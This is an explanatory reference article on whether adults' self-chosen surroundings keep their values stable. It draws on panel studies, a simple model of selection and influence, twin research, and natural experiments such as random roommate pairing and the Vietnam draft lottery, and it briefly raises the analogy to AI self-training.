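# Do people's chosen surroundings, partners and information keep their values stable, and would self-made training data do the same for AI?

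## How could choosing one's own experiences keep values stable?

Most adults have a large say in whom they spend time with, whom they marry, what work they do, where they live and which news they follow. They tend to choose what suits their existing values, then live with those choices for years. Psychologists and sociologists often treat this loop as one reason adults change slowly. AI developers have built a similar loop in self-training, in which a model learns from text it wrote or selected itself.

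Values are lasting priorities in life, such as tradition, security, equality or freedom. Most current research follows the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranged ten types of value in a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible and opposite ones conflict, so someone who cares a great deal about conformity will usually care less about independence. An attitude is a narrower judgement about something in particular, such as a party, a tax or mothers who go out to work, and it changes more easily with circumstances.

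Researchers measure how stable values are by surveying the same people repeatedly. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, through seven surveys between 2008 and 2020. It measured rank-order stability, the correlation between people's scores at two times, which is 1 if everyone keeps their place relative to everyone else and 0 if the earlier ranking doesn't predict the later one. Across nine values, it averaged 0.53 between neighbouring surveys, one to three years apart, and 0.44 over the full twelve years. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, 2016) found more stability among 270 people aged 20 to 28, with correlations of 0.69 over one four-year gap and 0.77 over the next. The two studies used different questionnaires,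 which may explain part of the difference.

A correlation of 0.53 looks low for something that is supposed to last, but much of the shortfall is noise in the answers. Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, cite an average correlation of 0.75 when people answer the same values questionnaire six weeks apart, and few people can have rearranged their priorities in six weeks. The Dutch figures point the same way. Waiting three years instead of one made almost no difference to the correlation, and waiting twelve years took off less than a tenth of a point. If noise takes the same cut from every correlation, the drop from 0.53 to 0.44 implies that real agreement with one's earlier self decays by only about 2 per cent a year. (This is a rough calculation, and it rests on the quarter of the original panel who answered every survey.)

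Rank order is only one kind of stability. If everyone in a population grew more cautious by the same amount, their rank order would stay the same even though their values had changed. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) found that average values shifted up to about age 40 in two German panels that ran for 18 and 26 years.

Smallenbroek and Stanciu draw on a theory of personality development in which the environment can modify values at any age, yet rank order becomes more stable with age until about 60. This is puzzling, because if a new job or new friends can still change a person at 45, twenty years of jobs and friends should have thoroughly reshuffled the ranking. One possible explanation is that people chose experiences that suited them instead of encountering them at random.

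Selection means that people enter surroundings or relationships that already match them. Influence, which sociologists also call socialization, means that the surroundings or relationships change the people in them. Friends, spouses and colleagues end up alike either way, so researchers cannot distinguish the two by measuring similarity at a single point in time. Much of the evidence concerns political and religious attitudes or personality traits, because researchers have followed those for longer and in more people than they have followed values themselves.

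### A model of the loop

A simple algebraic model shows what selection can and cannot do. It is an illustration made for this reference, with round numbers, and nobody has fitted it to data.

Let v stand for how much a person cares about something, say tradition, on a scale where the population average is 0. Each year the person meets an environment e, meaning the values that friends, work, news and the rest bring to bear, and v moves a fraction a of the way towards it:

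next year's v = v + a(e − v)

Selection enters through e. A share s of the environment matches the person, and the remaining 1 − s is what the population at large would supply, which is 0 on this scale. That makes e equal to s × v, and so

next year's v = [1 − a(1 − s)] × v

Each year therefore multiplies a person's distance from the average by 1 − a(1 − s). Suppose a is 0.1, meaning people close a tenth of the gap between themselves and their surroundings every year. With no selection (s = 0), the factor is 0.9 and the distance halves in about 6.6 years. With s = 0.8, the factor is 0.98 and halving takes about 34 years, most of an adult life. The person is just as easy to influence in both cases, but in the second, four-fifths of the influence pushes them towards the values they already hold.

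Real lives also contain accidents, such as a bereavement, a war or a persuasive teacher. If we represent these as a random shock to v each year, the shocks decay by the same factor as a person's starting values, so selection preserves them too. With s = 0.8, half the effect of a chance event at age 30 remains at 64. Selection slows the return to the average, but it doesn't bring people back to where they began. In a population that has lived under these rules for a long time, the correlation between people's values now and twelve years later would be 0.78 with s = 0.8, against 0.28 without selection. Over fifty years, the correlation with selection would fall to 0.36. The accumulated shocks would also leave people's values about twice as spread out as they would be without selection.

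At s = 1 the pull towards the average disappears. Surroundings then match the person exactly, so nothing corrects a shock and values drift further from where they started over the years. Perfect selection is so the least stable case in the long run. Surroundings more extreme than the person who picks them would push people outwards. The textbook summary of personality change in W. W. Norton's *Principles of Personality Continuity and Change* allows for this under the corresponsive principle, which holds that interactions between people and their environments can keep traits consistent or even magnify them.

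A stability figure alone can't show how much people select their surroundings, because only the product a(1 − s) affects how fast v decays. People who learn quickly but choose four-fifths of their surroundings (a = 0.1, s = 0.8) have a yearly factor of 0.98, and so do people who choose nothing and barely learn (a = 0.02, s = 0). *Beyond stability* (1992) reports Conley's 1984 estimate, drawn from 60 longitudinal studies, that the true yearly stability of extraversion and neuroticism in adults is also 0.98. The rough figure for Dutch values is close to this. Neither match is evidence for selection, since slow learning could produce the same figures.

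### Choosing by what one values now, or by what one always was

So far the chosen environment has followed v, whatever v happens to be that year. This is selection by current values. But people might instead choose according to something that never changes, such as an inherited temperament, and behaviour geneticists call the seeking out of surroundings that suit inherited dispositions niche picking. Write g for the unchanging trait. The environment is now s × g plus an average remainder, and

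next year's v = (1 − a) × v + a × s × g

Values now settle at v = s × g, a mix of the disposition and the population average, regardless of what happened earlier. With g = 1 and s = 0.8, that point is 0.8. The share s determines this point but doesn't affect how quickly people return to it. Half of any displacement disappears in 6.6 years.

The difference is clearest after an upheaval. Suppose a religious or political conversion moves someone with g = 1 to v = −0.5. With a = 0.1 and no further shocks, v then changes as follows.

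| What the surroundings follow | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person (s = 0) | −0.17 | −0.06 | −0.01 |
| Current values (s = 0.8) | −0.41 | −0.33 | −0.22 |
| Current values (s = 1) | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Fixed disposition (s = 0.8) | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

Converts who choose their company by their current values make friends in the new congregation or party, and those friends help keep them there. If they choose by disposition instead, they drift back to the sort of people they knew before, who lead them back to their old values. Real people presumably do some of each.

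The closest published model to this one is in *Patterns of Continuity* (Fraley and Roberts, 2005). In its equations, a trait and the environment influence each other, and random events disturb both. A constant, something like a genotype, also acts on the trait throughout life. When Fraley and Roberts removed the mutual influence between person and environment, correlations between earlier and later trait levels fell faster. These correlations levelled off above zero only when the model included the constant. Without it, they approached zero as the interval grew.

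Fraley and Roberts then fitted the equations to neuroticism, the tendency to worry and low mood, between the ages of 1 and 30. Correlations with the earliest scores did level off, at about 0.2 to 0.3. The full model missed the observed correlations by 0.19 on average (a root mean square), the model without two-way influence between person and environment by 0.21, and the model without the constant by 0.25. For this trait at these ages, then, the constant matters more than the two-way influence. Fraley and Roberts point out, though, that an unchanging feature of the environment would produce the same curves as an unchanging feature of the person. Their two-way influence also covers more than choice, since warm people draw warmth from whoever happens to be near. They show too that separating these processes takes at least three surveys, and preferably many more.

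In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, the sociologists Kiley and Vaisey (2020) use surveys of Americans' attitudes and habits to test two accounts of how someone answers the same question year after year. Under active updating, people adjust last year's answer for whatever is new, so changes last. Under settled dispositions, each answer is a personal baseline plus a temporary disturbance, so changes fade. Answers from three surveys can distinguish the two accounts. If changes last, the second answer should predict the third better than the first does. If people only fluctuate around a baseline, the first and second answers should predict the third equally well.

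Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, applied a refined version to 183 questions in three panels of the General Social Survey, for a total of 536 tests. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71 per cent of the tests and active updating in 16 per cent, and the rest were inconclusive. "Settled" here means that changes in people's answers did not last, though many people did change their answers. Lasting change was most common in religious and social behaviour, such as going to church or to a bar. Those habits are also choices of company, so they are an obvious place for a feedback loop to start.

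The 71 per cent is weaker evidence for fixed dispositions than it looks, because each panel covered only about four years. A yearly factor of 0.98 would give true correlations of 0.96 after two years and 0.92 after four, and noisy answers could easily hide so small a difference. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues report in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that the sociologist Lersch, using longer panels, found lasting change in 297 of 428 measures, though people moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations in a decade. Edelmann and colleagues themselves analysed 609 questions from seven panels in five countries. After setting aside passing fluctuation, they found that people changing during the study accounted for 9.4 per cent of the remaining variation for the median question, and 26 per cent at most. The rest came from differences already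 there when the study began. Adults do change lastingly, but not by much compared with how far apart they already are. None of these panels shows whether people change so little because they choose their surroundings.

### What would count as evidence

To conclude that selection keeps values stable, we need evidence on three points, and the algebra shows why no single one is enough.

For choice to keep values stable, people must actually select surroundings that match the values they already have. Similarity between people and their surroundings isn't enough to show this, because surroundings also influence people to become similar. The match has to exist when people first enter.

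The selected experience must also be able to change people's values. If a is zero, friends and newspapers have no effect on values, so choosing them carefully can't explain why values stay stable. Evidence that adults are little changed by their surroundings therefore supports the claim that values are stable, but counts against selection as the cause.

Finally, imposed experience must shift people more than chosen experience. In the model, someone who starts at 1 ends at 0.59 after five years in average surroundings, but at 0.90 after five years of choosing by current values with s = 0.8. Testing for that gap in real life requires experiences that people don't choose for themselves, such as those assigned by a lottery, a college housing office or an experimenter. It is also useful to follow people after the imposed period ends. Those whose choices follow a fixed disposition should go back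 to their old company and, within a decade or so, most of the way back to their old values, while those who choose by current values should keep much of the change and look for new company to match it.

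## How much do people's genes shape the surroundings they end up in?

Genes are the obvious candidate for a fixed disposition, since people keep the same ones for life. When people with different genes tend to end up in different surroundings, behaviour geneticists call this a gene–environment correlation. In 1977 Robert Plomin, John DeFries and John Loehlin described three ways it can happen.

The passive form of gene-environment correlation comes from parents, who supply both the genes and the home. Devout parents may pass on genes that incline a child towards religion and also take the child to church every Sunday. The evocative form comes from other people's reactions. A minister might notice a dutiful teenager and ask her to help run the Sunday school, and the work then makes religion matter more to her. The active form, called niche picking, comes from people's own choices. *Sources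 of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) gives the example of young adults with inherited conservative leanings who choose news sources and friends that affirm them.

Only the active form requires people to choose anything, and Plomin (2014) calls choice its essence in *Genotype-Environment Correlation in the Era of DNA*. Plomin also distinguishes gene–environment correlation from gene–environment interaction, in which people with different genes respond differently to the same surroundings. Someone whose temperament leads her to join a strict congregation is an example of correlation. It would be interaction if genetic differences made one member of that congregation more receptive to its teaching than another.

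Adoption gives an idea of how much the passive form can matter. *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Religiousness* (Koenig, McGue and colleagues, 2005) cites earlier work by Bouchard and colleagues that compared how religious people's childhood homes were with how religious they were as adults. The correlation was 0.53 for people raised by their biological parents and 0.10 for adoptees. Most of the likeness between religious homes and religious adults therefore seems to depend on shared genes. The low correlation for adoptees also suggests that long exposure to surroundings they didn't choose had little effect on their religiousness by adulthood.

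Scarr and McCartney (1983), in *How People Make Their Own Environments*, turned the three forms into a theory of development. Babies get whatever home their parents provide, so the passive form matters most in infancy. It declines towards adolescence, while the active form grows as children begin to pick their own friends and pastimes. The evocative form lasts throughout life. If this is right, identical twins should stay alike after they leave home, because they will pick similar surroundings, while fraternal twins and adoptive siblings should become less alike. Scarr and McCartney added that inherited preferences can account for most of the differences between people only if those people have "a rich array of opportunities".

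### Treating surroundings as a trait

Researchers usually measure genetic influence by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share half on average. The same method works on surroundings. For example, a researcher can ask each twin how religious their friends are, rather than how religious the twin is, and correlate the two twins' answers.

Suppose the correlation is 0.45 for identical twins and 0.30 for fraternal twins. The simplest model divides the differences between people into three parts: genes (A), surroundings that make both twins alike (C), and everything else, including errors in the answers (E). Identical twins share all of A and C, and fraternal twins share half of A and all of C, so

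A + C = 0.45

½A + C = 0.30

Subtracting the second line from the first gives ½A = 0.15, so A = 2 × (0.45 − 0.30) = 0.30. That leaves 0.15 for C and 0.55 for E. A is the heritability, the share of the differences between people in a particular population that is associated with genetic differences between them. A heritability of 0.30 for friends' religiousness would be evidence that people's genes affect which friends they have, though not necessarily that they chose those friends.

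Kendler and Baker, in *Genetic influences on measures of the environment*, gathered 55 studies of this kind, covering 265 measures. The average heritability, weighted by sample size, was 27 per cent, but heritability varied a good deal with the type of surroundings.

| Surroundings or events | Average heritability |
|---|---|
| Stressful events that depend on the person's own behaviour | 31% |
| Stressful events that don't | 17% |
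| Divorce | 35% |
| Warmth of parents, as their children report it | 34–37% |
| Control by parents, as their children report it | 15–17% |
| Family atmosphere (cohesion, conflict and so on) | 18–30% |
| Support from relatives | 31% |
| Support from friends | 17% |
| Friends who break rules or use drugs | 21% |
| Marital satisfaction | 28% |
| Marital conflict | 13% |

Kendler and Baker suggest that genes affect people's environments indirectly, through personality, and in particular through neuroticism, which predicts unpleasant events, and extraversion, which predicts pleasant ones. Consistent with this, events that people help to bring about were nearly twice as heritable as events outside their control. It is odd, however, that events outside their control were heritable at all, at 17 per cent. Either researchers wrongly classed some of those events as outside people's control, or inherited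 temperament affects what people remember and report.

Much of the table has little to do with choice. Children don't pick their parents, so when twins in one family report different amounts of warmth, their genes have probably influenced how warmly their parents treat them. The figures for friends are a better guide to niche picking, and they are fairly low, partly because a friendship depends on both people's genes and a twin study counts the friend's genes as part of the environment. The review focuses on surroundings that matter for mental health, so it has no averages for churches, newspapers or political company.

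Most of these studies relied on the twins' own reports. If genes affect how people see their lives, their surroundings could look heritable when only their perception is. Kendler and Baker therefore compared heritability across methods. It averaged 29 per cent for self-reports, 26 per cent for reports by relatives and other informants, and 14 per cent when researchers watched the behaviour. They think the last figure is too low because almost all the observers watched for only ten minutes, and such short samples are noisy.

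They support this with two studies in which twins answered the same questions twice, at least a year apart. The lasting part of people's tendency to experience stressful events was 65 per cent heritable, about double the figure from a single interview, and the lasting part of social support was 45 to 75 per cent heritable. Repeating the questions removes passing errors but not the effect of a lifelong gloomy outlook, which would look stable and heritable. The agreement between twins and their relatives is better evidence that the surroundings really differ.

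Identical twins may also share friends more often than fraternal twins do. Their answers would then match partly because they are describing the same people, and the formula would count all the extra likeness as genetic. This is a problem if they share friends simply because they like being together, but less so if their similar temperaments lead them to the same crowd, since that is niche picking.

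Twin studies are poor at measuring how poverty and coercion restrict choice. Two children in one household have the same family income, local crime rate and often school, so twin studies count the effects of these as shared environment (C). Plomin calls this an important limitation in research on children, though less of one for adult twins who live separate lives. A heritability figure also applies only to the time and place where it was measured. In a country with only one legal newspaper, for example, genes could not affect which newspaper people read.

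Genome-wide complex trait analysis can partly get around the problem by testing whether unrelated people with more similar DNA also have more similar surroundings, including surroundings that siblings share. It needs large samples. Plomin calculates that a study of 6,000 people has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a heritability of 15 per cent. But if children's DNA predicts their parents' income, that would be evidence of the passive form, because the children can't have chosen that income. To detect niche picking with DNA, researchers would need to study surroundings that people choose for themselves, preferably both before and after they enter them.

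### Religion and politics after leaving home

Scarr and McCartney's theory predicts that values should become more heritable as people gain independence. Koenig and colleagues tested this for religiousness in 169 identical and 104 fraternal pairs of male twins from Minnesota, whose average age was 33. The men answered nine questions on topics such as churchgoing, prayer and scripture, once about the present and once about when they were growing up.

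| | Growing up (recalled) | At about 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, identical twins | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Correlation, fraternal twins | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Genes | 12% | 44% |
| Surroundings the twins share | 56% | 18% |
| Everything else, including error | 32% | 38% |

The percentages come from a fuller model than the doubling formula, which would give 20 per cent for youth and 40 per cent for adulthood. Both methods show the genetic share rising with age, but neither estimates it precisely. The 95 per cent intervals for that share run from 0 to 40 per cent for youth and from 12 to 66 per cent for adulthood.

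The men may have misremembered the past. Each man also rated his twin, and a man's rating of himself correlated with his twin's rating of him at 0.86 for the present and 0.69 for the past, so the recollections were noisier but still informative. Results are similar for younger twins, who didn't have to rely on memory. Koenig and colleagues cite a Finnish study of 16-year-olds in which the heritability of religious fundamentalism was 0.11 for girls and 0.22 for boys.

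*Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes over a life time* (Hatemi, Funk and colleagues, 2009) combined repeated surveys of twins through childhood and adolescence with a one-off survey of adult twins. It found no genetic influence on political attitudes before adulthood. The influence of the family and other shared surroundings grew markedly between the ages of 9 and 17. A sizeable genetic influence appeared in the early twenties among those who had left their parents' home, and it stayed about the same for the rest of adult life.

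Critics of twin studies object that parents, teachers and friends may treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, which would make any attitude look more heritable than it is. Smith, Alford and colleagues (2012) tested purely environmental explanations for twins' political similarity and found little support for them. For religion, twins raised in separate homes provide a more direct check. Koenig and colleagues cite heritabilities of 0.43 and 0.39 for two kinds of religiousness in such twins, close to their own adult figure. Genetic similarity between spouses causes the opposite error. Their fraternal twins share more than half of the genes that matter, so the method underestimates the influence of genes and overestimates that of shared surroundings. However, this can't easily explain the change in the Minnesota twins, because they had the same parents at both ages.

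Heritability could have risen without any niche picking. It is a share of the total variance, so if parents' influence fades, the genetic share goes up even when genes have the same effect as before. The published figures allow a rough check. Religiousness scores had a standard deviation of 5.7 in youth and 7.2 in adulthood. Multiplying each share by the total variance puts the genetic part at about 4 in youth and 23 in adulthood, while the part due to shared surroundings fell from about 18 to 9. If only the shared part had changed, heritability would have risen from 12 to about 17 per cent, rather than to the reported 44. The intervals are wide, so this isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the variation due to genes grew in absolute terms.

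Even that result could arise without the men choosing surroundings that then changed them. Parents who take every child to church suppress any inherited differences between the children, and those differences can appear as soon as the parents stop. Koenig and colleagues favour a similar explanation. Leaving home ends the parents' control and lets young adults choose their company at the same time, so comparing twins before and after they leave can't separate the two effects.

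Koenig and colleagues separated external religiousness, such as attending services or belonging to a study group, from internal religiousness, such as prayer and the importance of faith. The heritability of external religiousness rose from 8 to 39 per cent. That of internal religiousness went from 20 to 34 per cent, but a model with no change fitted the internal answers about as well. Going to church is a choice of surroundings as well as a sign of belief, so the external result is fairly good evidence that inherited differences affect the company men keep once they are free to choose. If that company were strengthening inherited differences in faith, the heritability of internal religiousness should also have risen, but 273 pairs of twins are too few to tell whether it did.

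A larger and newer study did not find the expected rise. Kandler and colleagues studied 1,440 German families with twins aged about 15, 21 or 27. They included parents and other siblings so that the model could allow for spouse resemblance and estimate the passive form. They measured right-wing authoritarianism (a preference for obedience and established convention) and social dominance orientation (a preference for hierarchy between groups). Before the analysis, they registered predictions that the genetic share would grow with age and that the passive form would shrink. Neither changed significantly between the age groups.

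For authoritarianism, the influence that twins shared with each other but not with their other siblings did grow. It was negligible at 15 and significant in the two older groups. Kandler and colleagues suggest that twins talk more about politics as they reach voting age, or have friends in common. The passive form accounted for about 17 per cent of the variation in authoritarianism after correction for measurement error, and it was still present at 27.

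This is weak evidence against a rise, because the study measured each attitude with only four questions and had little power to detect differences between age groups. Kandler and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Hufer and colleagues that found more genetic variation, and less of the passive form, in young adults' left–right orientation than in adolescents'. But the German results make it harder to claim that heritability grows with age for political attitudes in general. Different attitudes may develop differently. An abstract by Emily Willoughby and colleagues, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Your political views are not your own* (2021), reports the largest genetic effects for religiousness and social liberalism, and the largest effects of the parental environment for political orientation and egalitarianism.

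### How choice can multiply a small inherited difference

In 2001, William Dickens and James Flynn used basketball to illustrate how a modest genetic advantage could turn into a large difference in ability. A boy who is slightly taller and quicker than his classmates enjoys the game more, so he plays more. He improves, a school team picks him, and he gets coaching that the others don't. By 18 he is far better than they are, mostly because of practice and coaching. An identical twin who grew up elsewhere would probably have followed a similar path, so a twin study would attribute the whole difference to genes.

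Dickens and Flynn wanted to explain how IQ could be highly heritable when average scores had risen much too fast for genetic change to be the cause. If genes affect IQ largely by steering people into different surroundings, a change in everyone's surroundings can still have a large effect. Knafo and Jaffee (2013), in *Gene–environment correlation in developmental psychopathology*, make the same statistical point about child development. A child's inherited tendencies provoke a reaction that strengthens the child's behaviour, and the whole cycle counts as heritability because the child's genes started it.

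The algebraic model of the value loop can include this. Suppose genes push a person's value v up by a small amount p every year, and the person also chooses surroundings by current values:

next year's v = [1 − a(1 − s)] × v + p

The value stops rising at v = p / [a(1 − s)]. With a = 0.1 and p = 0.02, it settles at 0.2 if people choose none of their surroundings (s = 0) and at 1.0 if they choose four-fifths of them (s = 0.8). The same genes therefore have five times the effect in the second case.

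In the model, choosing surroundings also magnifies the effects of chance events, but less than it magnifies the effects of genes, because a chance event happens once while genes have an influence every year. Heritability therefore rises. Suppose everyone starts out equal, and chance events have large enough effects that genes would eventually account for 10 per cent of the differences between people if nobody chose their surroundings.

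| Heritability | After 20 years | After 40 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection (s = 0) | 8% | 10% | 10% |
| Choice by current values (s = 0.8) | 10% | 18% | 37% |

The multiplier has a large effect but works slowly. If it were the main reason political attitudes become heritable, the genetic share should keep rising through middle age. Hatemi and colleagues instead found a sizeable genetic influence by the early twenties and no further rise. That pattern fits better with the end of parental control, or with people quickly finding surroundings that suit a fixed disposition. But the adults in that study belonged to different generations, and differences between generations could hide a gradual increase.

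Loehlin argued in the 1977 paper that, for anyone who hopes to intervene, it often matters in practice which of these routes genes take. He was replying to a critic who, as Plomin recalls, said it mattered "not one whit" whether genes acted through the outside world or through the ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins. In the model, if someone's value had settled at 1.0 in chosen company, it would fall to 0.48 after ten years in average company, and eventually to 0.2, even though the person's genes stayed the same.

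## Do jobs, colleges and neighbourhoods change people's values, or do people pick ones that fit?

Twin studies suggest that people's genes affect the company they keep, but these studies can't show whether that company then changes people. To find out, researchers survey people as they enter a new setting and again after they have spent time in it. People choose some of these settings, such as a career in the police, and get others by chance, such as a roommate picked by the housing office.

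### Police trainees, students and migrants

In *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues followed police recruits in England, psychology and business students at an English university, and Poles who had moved to Britain. For each group, they predicted which of Schwartz's ten values would suit the new setting. They expected police work, for example, to suit people who care about conformity and power, and to frustrate those who care most about self-direction (independent thought and action). They then checked whether newcomers already had suitable values and whether those values grew stronger.

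| | Police trainees | Psychology and business students | Polish migrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in every survey | 39 | 131 and 65 | 151 |
| First survey | Second week of training | Start of first year | Within three months of arrival |
| Time followed | 9 months | 2 years | 18 months |
| Compared at entry with | 912 British adults | Each other | 471 people in Poland |
| Values that differed as predicted | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 6 of 8 |
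| Overall gap on the predicted values, in standard deviations | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Significant later change in those values | None | None | Self-direction and power rose |

The overall gap combines several values into one distance, calculated here from the published test statistics. Bardi and colleagues describe the police difference as small, but their effect size is a share of variance. Only 39 of the 951 people were trainees, so they couldn't account for much of the variance even if their values were very unusual. The police figure is still the least reliable of the three, because the trainees and the general public answered different questionnaires.

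The students provide the best evidence of selection. Besides first-years in business and psychology, the researchers surveyed 107 prospective students who were fairly sure of their subject, 8 to 11 months before the courses began. Before university could have influenced them, future business students already cared more about power than future psychology students did, by 1.29 points on a nine-point scale, and less about other people's welfare. Within each subject, prospective students and first-years had similar values.

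Over the next two years, neither group changed significantly on the values that set them apart. But psychology students who were considering a career in management by their final year had come to care more about power, though the survey can't show whether the new plan or the new values came first.

Students don't always choose subjects that fit their values. Bardi and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Gandal, Roccas and others, in which Israeli economics students valued power and achievement more than other students did, and those finishing the degree were no different from those starting it. But they also cite Feather's 1988 study in Australia, which found no direct link between values and choice of subject. A 1999 study by Guimond, which looked at attitudes, seems to show influence without selection. Engineering students started with much the same views on crime as social science students,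 then grew more favourable to harsh punishments such as the death penalty.

The Polish migrants changed most. Across all ten values, the gap between them and British people of similar age fell from 1.6 standard deviations on arrival to 1.1 after 18 months. Bardi and colleagues suggest that values shift only when many parts of life change together. A police officer who likes independence can find it in a hobby, but a migrant may get a new job, friends, language and media all at once.

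However, the migrants may not have been learning British values. Taken individually, only self-direction and power changed significantly. Self-direction started near the British average and went past it. Power started well below the average in both countries, so its rise brought the migrants closer to Poles as well as to Britons. A repeated survey of similar people who stayed in Poland might have shown how much of the change had to do with Britain, but the study didn't include one.

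### Do settings strengthen the traits that led people into them?

Under the corresponsive principle, a setting strengthens the traits that led people into it. Bardi and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Roberts, Caspi and Moffitt in which people with more agency (roughly, drive and assertiveness) at 18 tended to have more stimulating jobs at 26. The principle predicts that those jobs would then increase their agency. In the algebraic model, someone whose surroundings are a fifth more extreme than they are (a = 0.1, s = 1.2) moves 2 per cent further from the average each year, which doubles the distance in 35 years.

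In *Military Training and Personality Trait Development*, Jackson, Thoemmes and colleagues (2012) measured the personalities of German school-leavers before the men entered the army, so they could test whether the army changed recruits or attracted men with certain traits. The men had to do public service but could choose between military and civilian work. Those who were less agreeable, less neurotic and less open to new experience at school were more likely to join the army. After training, recruits were less agreeable than a control group, and they were still less agreeable five years later. Jackson told Medical Xpress (2012) that the changes appeared to be small.

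The principle predicts the result for agreeableness, but not the results for neuroticism and openness. Men low in either of those traits were also more likely to join the army, yet The Psychologist reports that traits other than agreeableness changed in similar ways in both groups.

The idea that settings strengthen the traits that led people to them has less support when it comes to values. In the studies by Bardi and colleagues, newcomers differed in the predicted direction on twelve values: three among the police, three among the students and six among the migrants. Only one of the twelve, the migrants' self-direction, then grew significantly stronger. The migrants' concern for power, which started low, rose. The samples were too small to rule out modest strengthening, and two years may be too short to show it. Bardi and colleagues mention a 1997 study by Roberts that found effects of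 work on personality between young and middle adulthood, but not over several years within young adulthood. On these results, settings sometimes strengthen the traits that led people there, but not reliably.

### Roommates from the housing office

Logan Strother and colleagues studied roommates at two large American universities that paired first-year students more or less at random, which let them study influence separately from students' choice of roommate. More than 1,600 students reported their politics before and near the end of their first year, in 2009–10. Students with a more conservative roommate tended to become slightly more conservative, and those with a more liberal roommate slightly more liberal, as Strother explains in TheScienceBreaker's *College roommates influence each other's political ideology*. The researchers call the influence "modest but significant" in the title of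 their original paper, which is given in full in PsyPost's *College students' political views shift closer to their roommates' views over time* (2021).

Only 24 per cent of students gave themselves a different ideological label at the end of the year. According to Times Higher Education's *US students come round to room-mates' political views*, more than three-quarters of students whose roommate had different politics kept their own label. That is about the same proportion as among students in general, so living with someone with different politics can't have made people much more likely to switch. The share of students calling themselves liberal or far left fell from 47 to 44 per cent, and the conservative share rose from 18 to 19 per cent.

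Most of those who changed became more moderate. Noise in the answers could produce this by itself, since people who give an extreme answer once often give a milder one the next time.

Politics matters to students when they can choose their flatmates. The Economist's *Strange bedfellows* describes an experiment in which Shafranek asked students at a midwestern university to rate imaginary flatmates on a seven-point scale. Of about 40 attributes, membership of the other party lowered a flatmate's rating most, by 0.56 points. A housing office that pairs students at random therefore gives some of them flatmates they would have avoided. Even so, seven months of living with a randomly assigned flatmate had only a small effect.

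### The Vietnam draft lottery

In December 1969 the United States government drew birth dates at random to decide the order in which it would call young men to fight in Vietnam. *Caught in the Draft* (Erikson and Stoker, 2011) compared men with low and high numbers in a group of 260 who were first surveyed as high-school seniors in 1965. By 1973 those with low numbers, who were likely to be called, were more opposed to the war, were more liberal and voted more Democratic. A man's lottery number had a larger effect on his attitudes than the party he had identified with as a teenager. Republicans were especially affected. Those with low numbers were far more likely to leave their party than those with high numbers, according to Pacific Standard's *For Some Boomers, Political Affiliation A Matter of Chance*.

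Military service didn't explain these differences, so the threat of the draft seems to have been enough to cause them. The lottery differs from the roommate study because it randomly exposed men to a danger, but not necessarily to new companions.

Most of the effect didn't last. The differences in ideology and voting had faded when the men were surveyed again in 1982 and 1997, although Erikson and Stoker still found traces in the 1990s, mainly in opinions about the Vietnam War. Green, Davenport and Hanson (2018) surveyed 912 men between 2014 and 2016 for *Are There Long-Term Effects of the Vietnam Draft on Political Attitudes* and found no appreciable effect on a wide range of political attitudes. They also found no difference in voter records of turnout or party registration.

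Racial attitudes may have changed for longer. *The Vietnam Draft Lottery and Whites' Racial Attitudes* (Green and Hyman-Metzger, 2024) used General Social Survey interviews from 1978 to 2021 with 1,204 white men born between 1950 and 1952. Having their draft number called made these men 17 percentage points more likely to serve. It also made their attitudes towards Black people, and towards policies meant to help them, more favourable by an average of 0.07 standard deviations. If the whole effect came from the roughly one in six who served only because of the draft, those men's attitudes improved by about 0.43 standard deviations. The researchers think working closely with Black soldiers caused the change. Men who received lottery numbers in a year when the army called nobody showed no such change.

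In Green and Hyman-Metzger's model, the effect was 0.18 standard deviations in 1978 and shrank by about 0.0055 a year, which would bring it to zero around 2010. They detected no effect on party identification, ideology or voting. The racial result could be a fluke, because it isn't statistically significant after correction for the 28 comparisons they had planned.

The fading of the political effects counts against the idea that people preserve a change by choosing company to match it. At the model's rate for selection by current values, half of the lottery's effect would have remained after 34 years, but differences in voting disappeared within about ten. That is closer to what the model predicts if men chose their company by a fixed disposition, or didn't select it at all. A simpler explanation is that a low lottery number gave a man a strong personal reason to oppose one war and the president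 running it, and that reason disappeared when the draft ended. His opinions could have changed and changed back without his values changing much.

### Moving to another state

Americans choose where to live, but enough of them move between states that researchers can compare the same people in two places. In *Does Context Outweigh Individual Characteristics in Driving Voting Behavior?*, Cantoni and Pons (2022) used records of most American adults at six elections from 2008 to 2018, including 14.3 million people who changed states once. They modelled each person's behaviour as the sum of a fixed personal tendency and the effects of the state, the election, and having recently moved or being about to move.

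The fixed personal tendency accounts for people who were always likely to be Democrats and settle in Democratic states, so the effect of place is measured by how people change after they move. Suppose 30 per cent of adults in one state are registered Democrats, against 40 per cent in another. If moving from the first to the second raises a person's chance of being a registered Democrat by 3 percentage points, place explains 3 points of the 10-point gap, or 30 per cent, and differences between the states' residents explain the rest.

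By this method, place accounted for 37 per cent of the gap in turnout between high- and low-turnout states, and for 22 to 44 per cent of the gaps in party affiliation, depending on the measure. Turnout jumped at the first election after a move, which suggests that voting rules and close contests matter more than friends. Party affiliation changed more gradually, and Cantoni and Pons infer that other people have more influence on it.

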